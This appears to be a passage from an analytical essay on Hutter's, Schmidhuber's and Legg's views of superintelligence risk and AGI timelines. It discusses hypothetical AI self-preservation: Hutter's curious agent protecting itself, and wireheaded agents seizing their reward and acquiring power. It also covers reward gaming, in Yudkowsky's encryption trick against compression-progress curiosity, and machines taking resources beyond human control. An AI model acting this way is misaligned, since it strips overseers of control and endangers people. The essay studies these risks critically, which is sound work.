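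He suggested that the owner of a household robot reward and punish it as it works. He expected this to work reasonably well while the robot was below human level, but said that it "becomes critical" at human level. He compared it to bringing up children, who respond less to rewards as they get older. He had made the same point more strongly in 2012, that people choose the goals at first but their influence fades as the machines become more capable.

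Hutter also described an agent that needs no rewards from people. His DeepMind colleague Laurent Orseau had modified AIXI so that its reward was proportional to how much it learned about the world. Hutter said such an agent would be an ideal scientist and "completely autonomous of us". It would have to preserve itself, because a dead agent cannot learn, and it might build helpers and explore space. The 2012 article had traced the same kinds of behaviour to competition, but this agent would arrive at them by planning, without any rivals. Hutter introduced it in answer to a question about how to build a new intelligent species and put it on its own planet, a scenario that avoids the problem of what it would do on a planet where people already live. When asked about his own purpose in life, he said it was to build AGI.

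By 2024 safety was a regular part of Hutter's work. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) include a chapter on it in their 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and end the book by asking whether anyone can build superintelligent agents, whether someone inevitably will, and what the consequences might be. Legg wrote in an endorsement that the book takes the reader "right through to the safety of superintelligent machines". Hutter had worked on the first and third questions in 2012, and suspected then that it might already be inevitable that someone would build such agents.

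In November 2024 Hutter spoke at the University of Sydney, at a meeting described in Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024). According to a condensed transcript, *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he spoke last that day and was surprised that nobody before him had mentioned superintelligence. He left aside economic and political risks and talked only about machines as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. He warned that a small error in such a system could be catastrophic, then reviewed more than a decade of mathematical results on making ideal agents safer. He also wanted to protect the agents themselves, in case they were conscious. He ended by saying many questions remained open.

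Hutter had become more worried about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. In 2012 he had guessed that AIXI would probably not "take drugs" in this way, because doing so would shorten its life and so reduce its total reward. In Sydney he treated wireheading as one of the main dangers. According to a listener's comment posted with *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he invited doctoral students to prove or disprove a conjecture that a wireheaded agent would still protect itself and go on acquiring power and resources.

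The talk is also hard to reconcile with the 2012 article. One of the designs Hutter presented is an unambitious agent, whose goals reach only a short way into the future, so it has little reason to seek power. But in the evolutionary argument, agents that do not seek resources die out. A proof that an unambitious agent is safe does not show that it would survive among ambitious ones. Its makers would also have to stop other people from building rivals, which leads back to the tightly regulated society that Hutter had set aside. He evidently thinks that design can make a difference, but he does not answer his earlier question about evolutionary forces in the transcript.

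His public statements since then have mostly been about other topics. AIML (2025), the announcement of a talk he gave in Adelaide in November 2025, refers to systems "approaching and ultimately exceeding human intelligence" and does not mention risk. The omission is weak evidence that he changed his mind, since the talk was an introduction to his theory. In the same year he and Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published a paper on keeping learning agents close to what a trusted person would do (listed in ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*).

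In 2026 he came closer to a verdict. On his site, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he announced his first book for general readers, *Job-Less Utopia*, and a book with 13 co-authors on assessing whether AI is conscious. *Job-Less Utopia* argues that AGI and robots will "eventually permanently decouple economic productivity from human labor", and that governments can tax the extra output to pay everybody a guaranteed income. As the title suggests, Hutter thinks this would be good. The publisher's description, reproduced in *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter*, divides the argument into economics, employment, welfare, democracy, meaning and geopolitics, and does not mention machines that escape human control.

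The book's wording needs some caution as evidence, because Hutter acknowledges that the AI model Claude polished his English, though he says he reviewed and approved all of it. A hostile reviewer, whose review is also titled *Job-Less Utopia*, suspects that Claude did much more than polish. The reviewer complains mainly that most of the book is obvious, but also raises a more interesting question about political power. Workers have been able to pressure governments by striking, and the book concedes that "full automation extinguishes this lever entirely" and that the threat of revolt weakens once a state has autonomous weapons. Hutter's answer is that functioning democracies will correct themselves, because people who lose their jobs will be a majority and can vote for redistribution. The reviewer asks why people who are economically useless and cannot resist by force would keep any political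 power.

That objection resembles Hutter's own 2012 argument that those who contribute least to the competition end up without resources. The book's good outcome requires people to keep a claim on what the machines produce, and the claim's only protection is a political system that the machines, or their owners, continue to obey.

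## Jürgen Schmidhuber: curious machines that move into space and lose interest in humans

Hutter expected competing machines to take the resources that people live on. Schmidhuber also expects machines to want far more matter and energy than people use, but he thinks they will look for it in space. He predicts they will study humans closely for a while, then turn their attention to one another and have little more to do with people. He has repeated this forecast in talks and interviews for about ten years, drawing on his own formal work on the self-rewriting Gödel machine and a theory of curiosity.

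### Why the machines would leave

Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished AIs that are tools and imitate what people taught them from AIs that set their own goals. He compared the second kind to babies, who learn mostly by inventing small experiments and watching what happens. He said that his lab had built simple versions for decades, and that an AI without the freedom to set its own goals would never become as smart as one that had it. If he is right, the most capable AIs will work on projects that no human chose.

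Schmidhuber expects such machines to become scientists and to want more and bigger AIs. Most of the material for building them lies outside the Earth's biosphere, so he expects the machines to go and get it. At a WIRED conference in 2016 he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, and a colonised galaxy a few million years after that. "Humans are not going to play a big role there, but that's ok," he said. Futurism's report on the talk was headlined *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, but 2050 was his date for the factories. His timescale for the galaxy is at least physically possible, since the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and machines that averaged 3 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in a little over three million years.

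In a 2017 interview with the consultancy BCG, he also argued that the machines would pay us little attention. Beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, he said, because they can work with them or compete against them. Politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. Superintelligent AIs would be interested in other superintelligent AIs and "not so much in frogs and humans and ants". He added that people do not kill ants just because ants are less intelligent, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

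Schmidhuber therefore thinks people should fear those who want the same things they do. "The worst enemy of a man is another man," he said in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He rejected the premise of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains, because a brain produces about 30 watts and keeping a person alive takes much more than that.

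For a time, the machines would have a reason to look after us. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that they would be "super interested" in humans and in their own origins as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. According to a podcast description on VoiceRank, AI scientists will be so fascinated by their origins that they will want to protect life. In 2024 Schmidhuber imagined a future AI civilisation looking back at humanity as the brief flash in which biology turned into AI.

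This argument does not depend on the machines being kind, because wiping out a species takes effort, and a machine that neither needs people nor competes with them has no reason to make that effort.

### From competition to reassurance

Schmidhuber did not offer this reassurance in 2011. When Kruel asked, without setting a time limit, how likely it was that badly done AI would wipe people out, he joked "Low for the next few months" and gave no estimate for any longer period. Kruel also asked how likely an AI was to improve itself to a massively superhuman level within hours or days. Schmidhuber answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his group's own work seemed "almost there".

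In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* he also called attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "doomed". He wrote that many users would give their AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human goals, and that the available resources would help decide which AIs multiplied. Hutter wrote something similar a year later. Schmidhuber did not suggest that the AIs that multiplied would leave people alone, and he guessed that the risks from AI were "less predictable" than other existential risks.

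By 2017 he sounded much calmer. He said in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that he was "not worried at all" and that nobody else had reason to worry. His reason was that machines could colonise the whole Milky Way, which humans never could, and that this was wonderful. Someone could agree with this and still worry about what happens to people. His lack of worry therefore combines a prediction that machines will leave humans alone with a belief that the future will be good even if humans no longer matter much in it. Only the prediction is relevant to how likely people are to survive.

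According to Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*, Schmidhuber told CNBC in about 2018 that he had talked for hours with Elon Musk, who had warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He said he had tried to allay Musk's fears by explaining that AIs were at some point "just going to lose interest in humans".

The public alarm of 2023 did not change his mind. In May of that year he told The Guardian that what was coming was inevitable and that people should learn to embrace it (Taylor, 2023, *Optimistic Rise Of Artificial Intelligence Is Not To Be Feared*). In a podcast recorded a month later, he called existential risk from AI overhyped compared with threats that already exist, according to VoiceRank's summary. He also saw limits to how far anyone could guarantee human values in advanced systems. So he was still pessimistic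 about control, as he had been in 2011, but had come to think that losing it mattered less.

Schmidhuber now says little about control. In 2024 an audience member asked him whether AI might become self-aware and whether people could then lose control of it. He replied that he did not have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. He then explained at length how a robot that models the world will end up modelling itself, and said that machines had been self-aware in this sense for decades, but he did not return to the question of control.

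He acknowledges that people will use AI to harm one another. Asked in 2024 how to prevent this, he said that nobody could, because there is no "us", only eight billion people with different opinions about what is good for them. He said that both sides in the war in Ukraine were using AI in drones, and that no great power would give up AI weapons while it feared that others would build them. Still, he was much more worried about hydrogen bombs, which could wipe out most of civilisation within two hours without any AI. This comparison covers only current and near-term AI weapons, not the superintelligent machines he expects later.

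His main reassurance about misuse is that most AI research is meant to help people. In about 2018 he said that 95 per cent of it was about making human lives longer, healthier and happier. In 2024 he again put the helpful share at 95 per cent, with the other 5 per cent going to weapons, and explained that companies have to sell products that customers think are good for them. The figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement, since it stayed the same for six years while the field changed greatly. It is also of little use for judging danger, because the same technique can serve both purposes. In the 2024 talk, he described pattern recognition being used to find both dangerous cells in breast tissue and camouflaged tanks.

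More recently Schmidhuber has stressed how cheap AI will become. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, from about 2025, he says that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. He expects that everyone will then own powerful AI and that a few big companies will not control it. He presents this as good news, which it is for anyone worried about monopoly, but it is also the situation he described to Kruel in 2011, in which many users give powerful AIs whatever goals they like.

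### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), starts with two programs. The first deals with the outside world, for example by learning from reward. The second searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, the formula for what the machine should maximise.

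The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old code, including the proof searcher.

A delivery robot that takes ten seconds to plan each route could make more deliveries with a two-second planner. Before switching, it must prove that switching now is better than keeping its current code and continuing to search, since it might find a one-second planner tomorrow. Schmidhuber therefore calls every such rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms.

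The demand for proof also limits the machine. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, and a real one must also ignore those whose proofs would take too long to find. This does not trouble Schmidhuber, who thinks that without a proof humans "cannot do much either". But engineers often adopt unproven improvements because they did well in tests. In 2011 Schmidhuber still spoke of a practically feasible Gödel machine as something somebody might publish one day.

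The design works with any goal that can be written as a formula. Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) calls this goal "an arbitrary user-defined utility function". The machine evaluates each rewrite using its current utility function, so it will normally keep that function. A rewrite that made the delivery robot pursue astronomy would lead to fewer deliveries, so the robot could not prove that the rewrite was an improvement. A Gödel machine whose formula accurately specified protecting people would keep protecting them however intelligent it became, and one with a harmful goal would pursue it just as persistently.

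The Gödel machine alone gives no reason to expect machines to lose interest in humans. It supports Schmidhuber's belief that machines could improve themselves enormously, but what they pursue depends on the formula. He derives the loss of interest from making curiosity the goal. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) points out that a Gödel machine could pursue the objective of a curious agent. Such a machine would set its own goals in the sense that it would choose and drop projects, while the formula that made them attractive stayed the same.

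### Curiosity as compression progress

Schmidhuber sets out the theory of curiosity most fully in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). The agent stores everything it has ever observed and keeps trying to describe that record in fewer bits. Whenever it finds a shorter description, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

$$r_{t+1}=C(p_t,h_{t+1})-C(p_{t+1},h_{t+1})$$

Here h is the agent's whole history so far, p is its compression program, and C is the number of bits p needs to encode h. Both terms use the same history, so the agent earns reward only when its compression program improves. If it learns to encode its history in 900 bits instead of 1,000, it earns a reward of 100. If it still needs 900 bits the next day, it earns nothing more, however useful the regularity it found.

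Schmidhuber's example of a large reward is Newton's law of gravity, a few symbols that shorten the description of every recorded falling apple. His examples of boredom are a dark room, which the agent can already describe in almost no bits, and a screen full of white noise, whose description no amount of study will shorten. A good song lies between the two. It is unfamiliar enough to contain a new pattern and familiar enough for the listener to pick it up, though it also becomes dull after ten hearings.

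In 1990 Schmidhuber rewarded a system for its prediction errors, assuming that it had something to learn wherever it predicted badly. Such a system could watch static forever, because static is always unpredictable. He corrected this in 1991 by rewarding improvements in prediction instead, so the system no longer had a reason to keep watching static.

An agent rewarded for past progress still needs a way to decide where to look next. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) define a thing as interesting if the agent can expect further progress from it. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they confirmed the trend in experiments on three very simple kinds of universal computer. If the chance halved with every fruitless hour of computing, it would fall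 to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten hours. An agent that has learned nothing new from something for a long time therefore has good reason to move on.

### Whether a bored machine would leave people safe

This theory gives good support to Schmidhuber's prediction that machines will lose interest in humans. A machine that has found every pattern it can in human life gains nothing by studying people further. It would probably stop long before then, because Schmidhuber's curious agent also gets bored with a subject when it can make faster progress elsewhere. If a day spent studying humans saves it 1,000 bits and a day spent studying other machines saves 10,000, it will study the other machines, even though humans still have plenty to teach it.

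Humans might continue to interest the machines because they keep writing songs, starting wars and proving theorems, any of which might contain something new. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also allow that a new object can be interesting because it helps to explain what the agent already knows, and humans might continue to help explain the machines' own origins. But machines that thought a thousand times faster than people would presumably also produce new things much faster, so few of them might spend time studying humans, even if they still found humans mildly interesting.

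The theory fits less well with Schmidhuber's comparison to frogs. He says that AIs will be interested in other AIs because they are similar, but an observer can more easily compress something similar to what it already knows. *Driven by Compression Progress* describes how an observer can encode a new face as a familiar prototype plus a few deviations. A machine could encode another machine of the same design as itself plus a few deviations, and would soon be bored. Machines would fascinate one another only if they were different or inventive enough to be surprising. The comparison therefore depends on the other half of his argument, that beings attend to those they can cooperate or compete with. That interest comes from usefulness, and it would also give a machine reason to attend to humans who had something it wanted or stood in its way.

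The promise of protection is much weaker, because the machines have a reason to protect humans only while they still have something to learn about them. Schmidhuber can answer that the machines will have left for space by the time they lose interest, but that claim depends on where the resources are rather than on curiosity.

Even while it lasts, an agent's curiosity about humans gives them little protection. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that adults punish children who burn ants with a magnifying glass, and that this is how children learn moral values. Such children are curious about ants. Scientists who are fascinated by mice keep them in cages and dissect them. An agent rewarded for saved bits gets as much reward for a discovery that harms its subject as for one that does not, provided the harm does not prevent later discoveries. The agent also keeps its complete record, since in Schmidhuber's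 words "the data is holy". Once it had recorded enough, it could go on looking for patterns in the record after the people in it had died.

Schmidhuber knows that the theory leaves out harm. In the 2008 paper he says he will not worry about the possibility that curiosity can "kill the cat". He means harm to the curious agent, and he gives even less attention to harm to whatever the agent is curious about. He also concedes to The Hindu that humans have exterminated many species by accident. That is what one would expect of a powerful being that had lost interest in its neighbours.

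All of this applies only to machines whose main goal is curiosity, and Schmidhuber himself said in 2011 that users will build machines with every sort of goal. His best reply is that machines free to follow their curiosity will outdo the rest. But *Driven by Compression Progress* also says that sufficiently general agents will discover how useful exploration is, whatever their goal. A machine built to make money would then be curious about people as a means to that end. Once it understood them well enough, it would lose interest in studying them but go on using what it had learned to make money from them.

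### Encrypted data and the missing reply

In 2009 Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the Singularity Summit, and Eliezer Yudkowsky raised an objection during the questions. Yudkowsky recounted the exchange in his 2016 MIRI talk *AI Alignment*. By his account, Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should increase the compression of its environmental data and pointed out that science and art both do this. Yudkowsky replied that science does increase compression, but that a machine could increase it far more by building a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

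Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a 256-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the machine has to store about a million bits. Then the device reveals the key, and the machine can replace the whole stream with the key and a short program that prints 1s. This saves more than 99 per cent of the bits, perhaps more than discovering a law of nature would save, and the process can start again with a new key. The 1991 correction does not help here, because the stream looks like noise at first but turns out to be simple.

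Yudkowsky may have been answering a stronger claim than the one Schmidhuber made. The New Atlantis (2009), which reported on the talk as it happened, describes a theory of music, caricature and humour and mentions no proposal about what goal to give an AI. Either way, the objection matters for Schmidhuber's forecast that curious machines will be fascinated by life, because they might find solving puzzles more rewarding.

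Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in the same year, using a generator that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, worked out that the objection fails for an ideal agent with unlimited computing time. Such an agent could try every possible seed until one reproduced the sequence, so it would already have a short description and learning the seed would save it nothing. The objection succeeds for agents with limited computing power, the kind Schmidhuber designed the theory for.

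Schmidhuber could also defend himself with the formula, which compares the old and new compression programs on the same history. After the key appears, that history includes the key. A program that had already learned to look for keys and use them would compress the stream at once, so the old program would do as well as the new one and the reward would be zero. On this reading the trick works properly only the first time, like any other regularity the agent has learned. The device could avoid this by hiding each stream in a new way, so that the machine learned a new technique from every puzzle. That would be harder to build, but a superintelligent machine could presumably manage it, and it would still not need people.

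It is unclear whether Schmidhuber ever made either defence. Yudkowsky does not mention a reply. Looks thanks Schmidhuber for "helpful discussion", so Schmidhuber evidently knew about the problem by 2010, but Looks does not report what he said.

Looks suggests fixing this by weighting the data by importance. The machine would get no reward for compressing a pseudorandom sequence, but it would get some for compressing books or images of human faces. He admits that this is less elegant than the original principle, though perhaps more practical. Somebody would have to choose the weights, and that choice could give the machine a reason to stay interested in people by making it care about human life more than about anything else.

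## When human-level AI would arrive, and how the forecasts have fared

Schmidhuber expects human-dominated history to end in about 2040, when machines that set their own goals start to improve themselves rapidly. Legg has predicted since about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the second half of the 2020s, and as of late 2026 he still does. Hutter wrote only that a technological explosion may occur this century. Only Legg's forecast is precise enough to score, though he has given several versions that differ slightly.

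### Legg's curve

Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December, wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI for 2025. When he tried to state his beliefs more exactly, the most likely year was still about 2025, but the mean moved to 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. His 90 per cent range was 2018 to 2036.

In later posts he described the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war got in the way. This kind of curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls away slowly, which suits a waiting time that could turn out to be very long. The logarithm of the wait follows an ordinary bell curve with centre μ and width σ, which gives

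$$\text{mode}=e^{\mu-\sigma^2},\qquad \text{median}=e^{\mu},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

Counting from 2010, Legg's mode is 15 years and his mean is 18. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ:

$$e^{3\sigma^2/2}=\frac{18}{15}=1.2,\qquad \sigma\approx 0.35$$

The median is then 16.9 years, so the curve reaches 50 per cent at about the start of 2027. It reaches 90 per cent after 16.9 × e^(1.28 × 0.35), or about 26.5 years, in 2036 or 2037.

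The shortest range that contains 90 per cent of this curve runs from about 2018 to 2037, almost exactly the range in Legg's post. About 2 per cent of the curve falls before 2018 and 8 per cent after 2037.

The dates Legg gave Kruel in 2011 are harder to fit to the curve. Asked when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. His answer leaves a 10 per cent chance that it arrives after 2050, whereas the curve leaves less than 1 per cent. Kruel's question also ruled out wars and disasters, so the conditions do not explain the difference. The three dates lie almost exactly on a different log-normal curve, since they are 8, 18 and 40 years after 2010 and each wait is a little over twice the one before. That curve is nearly twice as wide, with σ at about 0.63 and a mean of 2032. It gives about a one in four chance that human-level AI would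 still not exist in 2037, against one in ten on the original curve.

On the last day of 2011 Legg wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, with the same mode and mean. He was evidently settled on the middle of the forecast but much less sure how late human-level AI might arrive. In early 2011 someone in an online discussion attributed to him a 95 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2045. That figure does not appear in the 2009 post, and the curve would give 98 per cent by then, so it is safer not to count it among his forecasts.

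### Why Legg expected it in the 2020s

Legg's 2009 post starts from a graph of the fastest supercomputers over the previous 50 years. He expected the top machines to reach 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

He looked partly to neuroscience for those. He thought the brain's system for learning from reward was nearly understood, but he called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack" and doubted that neuroscientists would help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would solve the problem first, by producing generative models within the next ten years that were powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

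That guess was largely right. Large language models are generative models, and they became impressive at about the time he named, though they were not developed from the techniques he listed, such as liquid computation and slow feature analysis.

In 2023 Legg gave Patel a different explanation of the forecast. He said he had formed it in about 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use them would therefore become more valuable, people would look harder for such algorithms, and each success would attract more investment. Legg expected that during the 2020s people would become able to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually make AGI possible.

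This explains what happened better than the 2009 post, which discusses neuroscience at length and does not mention the growth of data. Legg may have held both views all along. But people tend to remember the reasons that turned out to be right, and his dates are slightly inconsistent, since in an earlier post he traced the prediction to 1999.

Carl Shulman objected to Legg's confidence at the time, in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He pointed out that other clever people who knew the field gave very different dates, so anyone who put 90 per cent on a window of 18 years ought to be able to say why they were wrong. Legg replied that hardly anyone followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked gave estimates similar to his, though he admitted that they were quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive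 scientist at MIT, who disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and then dismissed cognitive science as unlikely to help.

Shulman made the stronger argument. Legg gave a reason to expect AGI in the 2020s but very little reason to be so confident about it, and the dates he gave Kruel in 2011 suggest that he was not quite that confident. Still, his reply about Tenenbaum counts against the common suspicion that AI forecasters predict what they would like to see.

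### Schmidhuber's Omega

Schmidhuber reached his date very differently. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture*, a 2023 magazine piece, he says he found "a beautiful pattern of exponential acceleration" in 2014. It begins with the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. A quarter of that time is about 3.5 billion years, roughly the age of life on Earth. A quarter of that takes him back about 900 million years, to when he says animal-like life emerged. Dividing by four again gives him the first mammals, and further divisions give the first primates, the first hominids, stone tools and the control of fire. The intervals shrink towards a point he calls Omega, in "2040 or so".

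After 15 divisions the interval is 13 years. Schmidhuber places that step in 2030 and predicts that cheap AIs will have the power of a human brain by then. Strictly, this puts Omega in 2043.

The pattern is weak evidence for the date. Nearly all of its milestones are so old that they would fit many other dates equally well. Moving Omega a century later changes each of the first ten intervals by less than 1 per cent. Only the last few intervals, of about 206, 51 and 13 years, narrow Omega down, and they place milestones in the late 1830s, the early 1990s and 2030. Important inventions are easy to find near the first two of these dates. Someone has to choose which events count, and people remember recent events in far more detail than distant ones. Schmidhuber raised this doubt himself in about 2007, when he presented an earlier version in which the intervals halved.

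The series also cannot continue as it stands, because the next intervals would be about three years, then ten months, then ten weeks, with infinitely many milestones before Omega.

His forecast for 2030 has a firmer basis, the price of computing, which he says has fallen tenfold every five years since 1941. Legg's rough figure for a brain is 10^16 operations a second, which about ten of the best gaming cards of 2022 could reach with their fastest low-precision arithmetic. At Schmidhuber's rate, the same money would buy ten times as much computing by 2027, so cheap brain-scale hardware by 2030 is quite plausible. But Legg already considered the hardware problem nearly solved in 2009, and nobody can tell from the price of computing when a program will be able to use that much computation as well as a person does.

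Hutter's argument about speed gives no starting date either. Its ever shorter doubling times add up to four years, but those years begin only once AIs have taken over the research. Because he was cautious enough not to name a year, he can't be judged right or wrong about when human-level AI arrives.

### From "human level" to "minimal AGI"

Legg helped create the confusion about what everyone was forecasting. In Google DeepMind's 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he tells the mathematician Hannah Fry that the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to write a book about machines that could do many different things. Legg suggested adding the word "general" to the name, which gave "artificial general intelligence". He meant it to name a field of study, but people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, using the term for a machine that nobody had defined.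 Legg said that he perhaps should have defined it at the start. He later learned that somebody else had used the term in a 1997 conference paper.

In his 2009 post, Legg forecast "roughly human level AGI" but did not say what would qualify as that. The closest he came to a test in 2011 was telling Kruel that AGI would be getting close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and use its understanding of one game in another.

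By October 2023 Legg had defined AGI, telling Patel that it was a machine that could do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do, possibly more. Two years later he gave Fry the same definition and called it "minimal AGI". He chose this threshold because a machine below it would still fail at things we expect people to be able to do, while a much higher threshold would exclude many people too. He placed full AGI, which covers the best that human minds have achieved, above minimal AGI, and superintelligence above both. He said he had repeatedly tried and failed to define superintelligence well.

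Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The machine would first have to match typical human performance on a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, and a single failure would rule it out. Then a team would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do but the machine cannot. The team could examine the machine's internal workings and try whatever it liked. If the team found no such task, Legg would say that, for most practical purposes, the machine was a minimal AGI.

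The "minimal" standard is harder to meet than the word suggests. A system could prove new theorems and speak 150 languages and still fail because it could not learn a new job over several weeks. Legg rejected a rival test, turning $100,000 into $1 million, because most people would fail it and a narrow trading program might pass.

The level of AI that Legg is forecasting has not changed since 2023, except that it now has a name. It is impossible to say whether it changed before then, because "roughly human level" could have meant an ordinary person or the full range of human ability. The reading least favourable to Legg is that his 2009 forecast was about full AGI. He now expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. That is later than the 2009 forecast's mean of 2028 but still within its range of 2018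 to 2036.

DeepMind, which Legg cofounded and works for, uses the harder definition. According to 凤凰网, it defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Legg could therefore announce minimal AGI before DeepMind considers AGI achieved.

### How the forecasts have fared

In December 2011 Legg made a shorter-term forecast, that an impressive "proto-AGI" would exist within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. He was right about the kind of system but about three years early. By the end of 2019 researchers had separate programs that had learned each of these abilities, but no impressive system that combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that captioned images, chatted, played video games and controlled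 a robot arm, though it did not process sound.

His forecast for supercomputers was closer. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 0.44 × 10^18 calculations a second on the benchmark he used, slightly less than half of what he had predicted.

On AGI itself, Legg expected it much sooner than most of the people whom pollsters asked. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, collects the surveys of the time. Most of them asked for the same three dates as Kruel:

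| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's curve, as worked out above | 2021 | 2027 | 2036–37 |
| Legg's answer to Kruel, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Kruel's interviews, median | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Experts at the AGI conference, 2009 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Future of Humanity Institute survey, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Researchers in the surveys Bostrom used | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

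Even these groups leaned towards optimism. The 2009 survey took place at a conference for people trying to build AGI, and h+ Magazine reported that all but four of the participants were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts (2018), which collects such forecasts, found that nearly half of 60 people surveyed at the 2011 conference expected AGI before 2030. But in a broader poll in 2006, 82 per cent thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away or would never come. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* estimates that surveying people who already work on AGI could make the median forecast earlier by as much as a few decades, but allows that they might understand the subject better.

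If minimal AGI arrives by 2030, Legg's forecast will have been closer than the median forecast of every group in the table. It has not arrived yet. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Legg rejected claims that it had. 凤凰网 reports that he thought the model fell short even of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. Legg had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, and he was now denying such a claim himself, although he had a test that others could apply.

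His reasons had been clear in December 2025, when he told Fry where AI systems still fell short. They were poor at learning new skills over an extended period. They recognised objects well but reasoned badly about them, for example when a blue car looked smaller than a red one only because it was further away. They also had trouble counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of this and guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it might be one or five.

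In that interview Fry praised Legg for sticking to 50 per cent by 2028 for over a decade, and Legg repeated the figure in September 2026. But keeping a forecast at 50 per cent as the deadline approaches makes it bolder. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, Legg's original curve gives a 63 per cent chance of AGI by the deadline, with 48 points falling before September 2026 and 15 after. Since AGI had not arrived by September 2026, the chance of it arriving by the deadline was then 15 out of the remaining 52 points, or a little under 30 per cent. The same calculation gives about 49 per cent for October 2023, when Legg told Patel 50 per cent, and 35 per cent for December 2025, when he gave Fry the same figure.

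So in 2023 his view still matched his earlier forecast. Since then he has in effect become more confident that AGI is close, even though he gives the same figure. That change is reasonable if the evidence has changed enough, and there is good reason to think it has.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who are amateurs with professional-grade forecasting skill, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. In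 a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

These results support Legg's general expectation of fast progress, but they do not show whether his date is right. Todd mostly scored forecasts of how well AI would do at particular tasks, whereas whether a system counts as minimal AGI depends on its weakest abilities. AI can improve quickly at mathematics while a few ordinary abilities lag for years. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as one would expect if systems that excel at some tasks still cannot take over most jobs.

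### What good timing shows about judgement of risk

Legg's record is a reason to take him seriously when he says that powerful AI is near. He correctly predicted the decade of the big advances when most people thought they were much further off, and he held to his view through years when it was unfashionable. This weakens the common objection to his warnings that the danger is too remote to worry about now.

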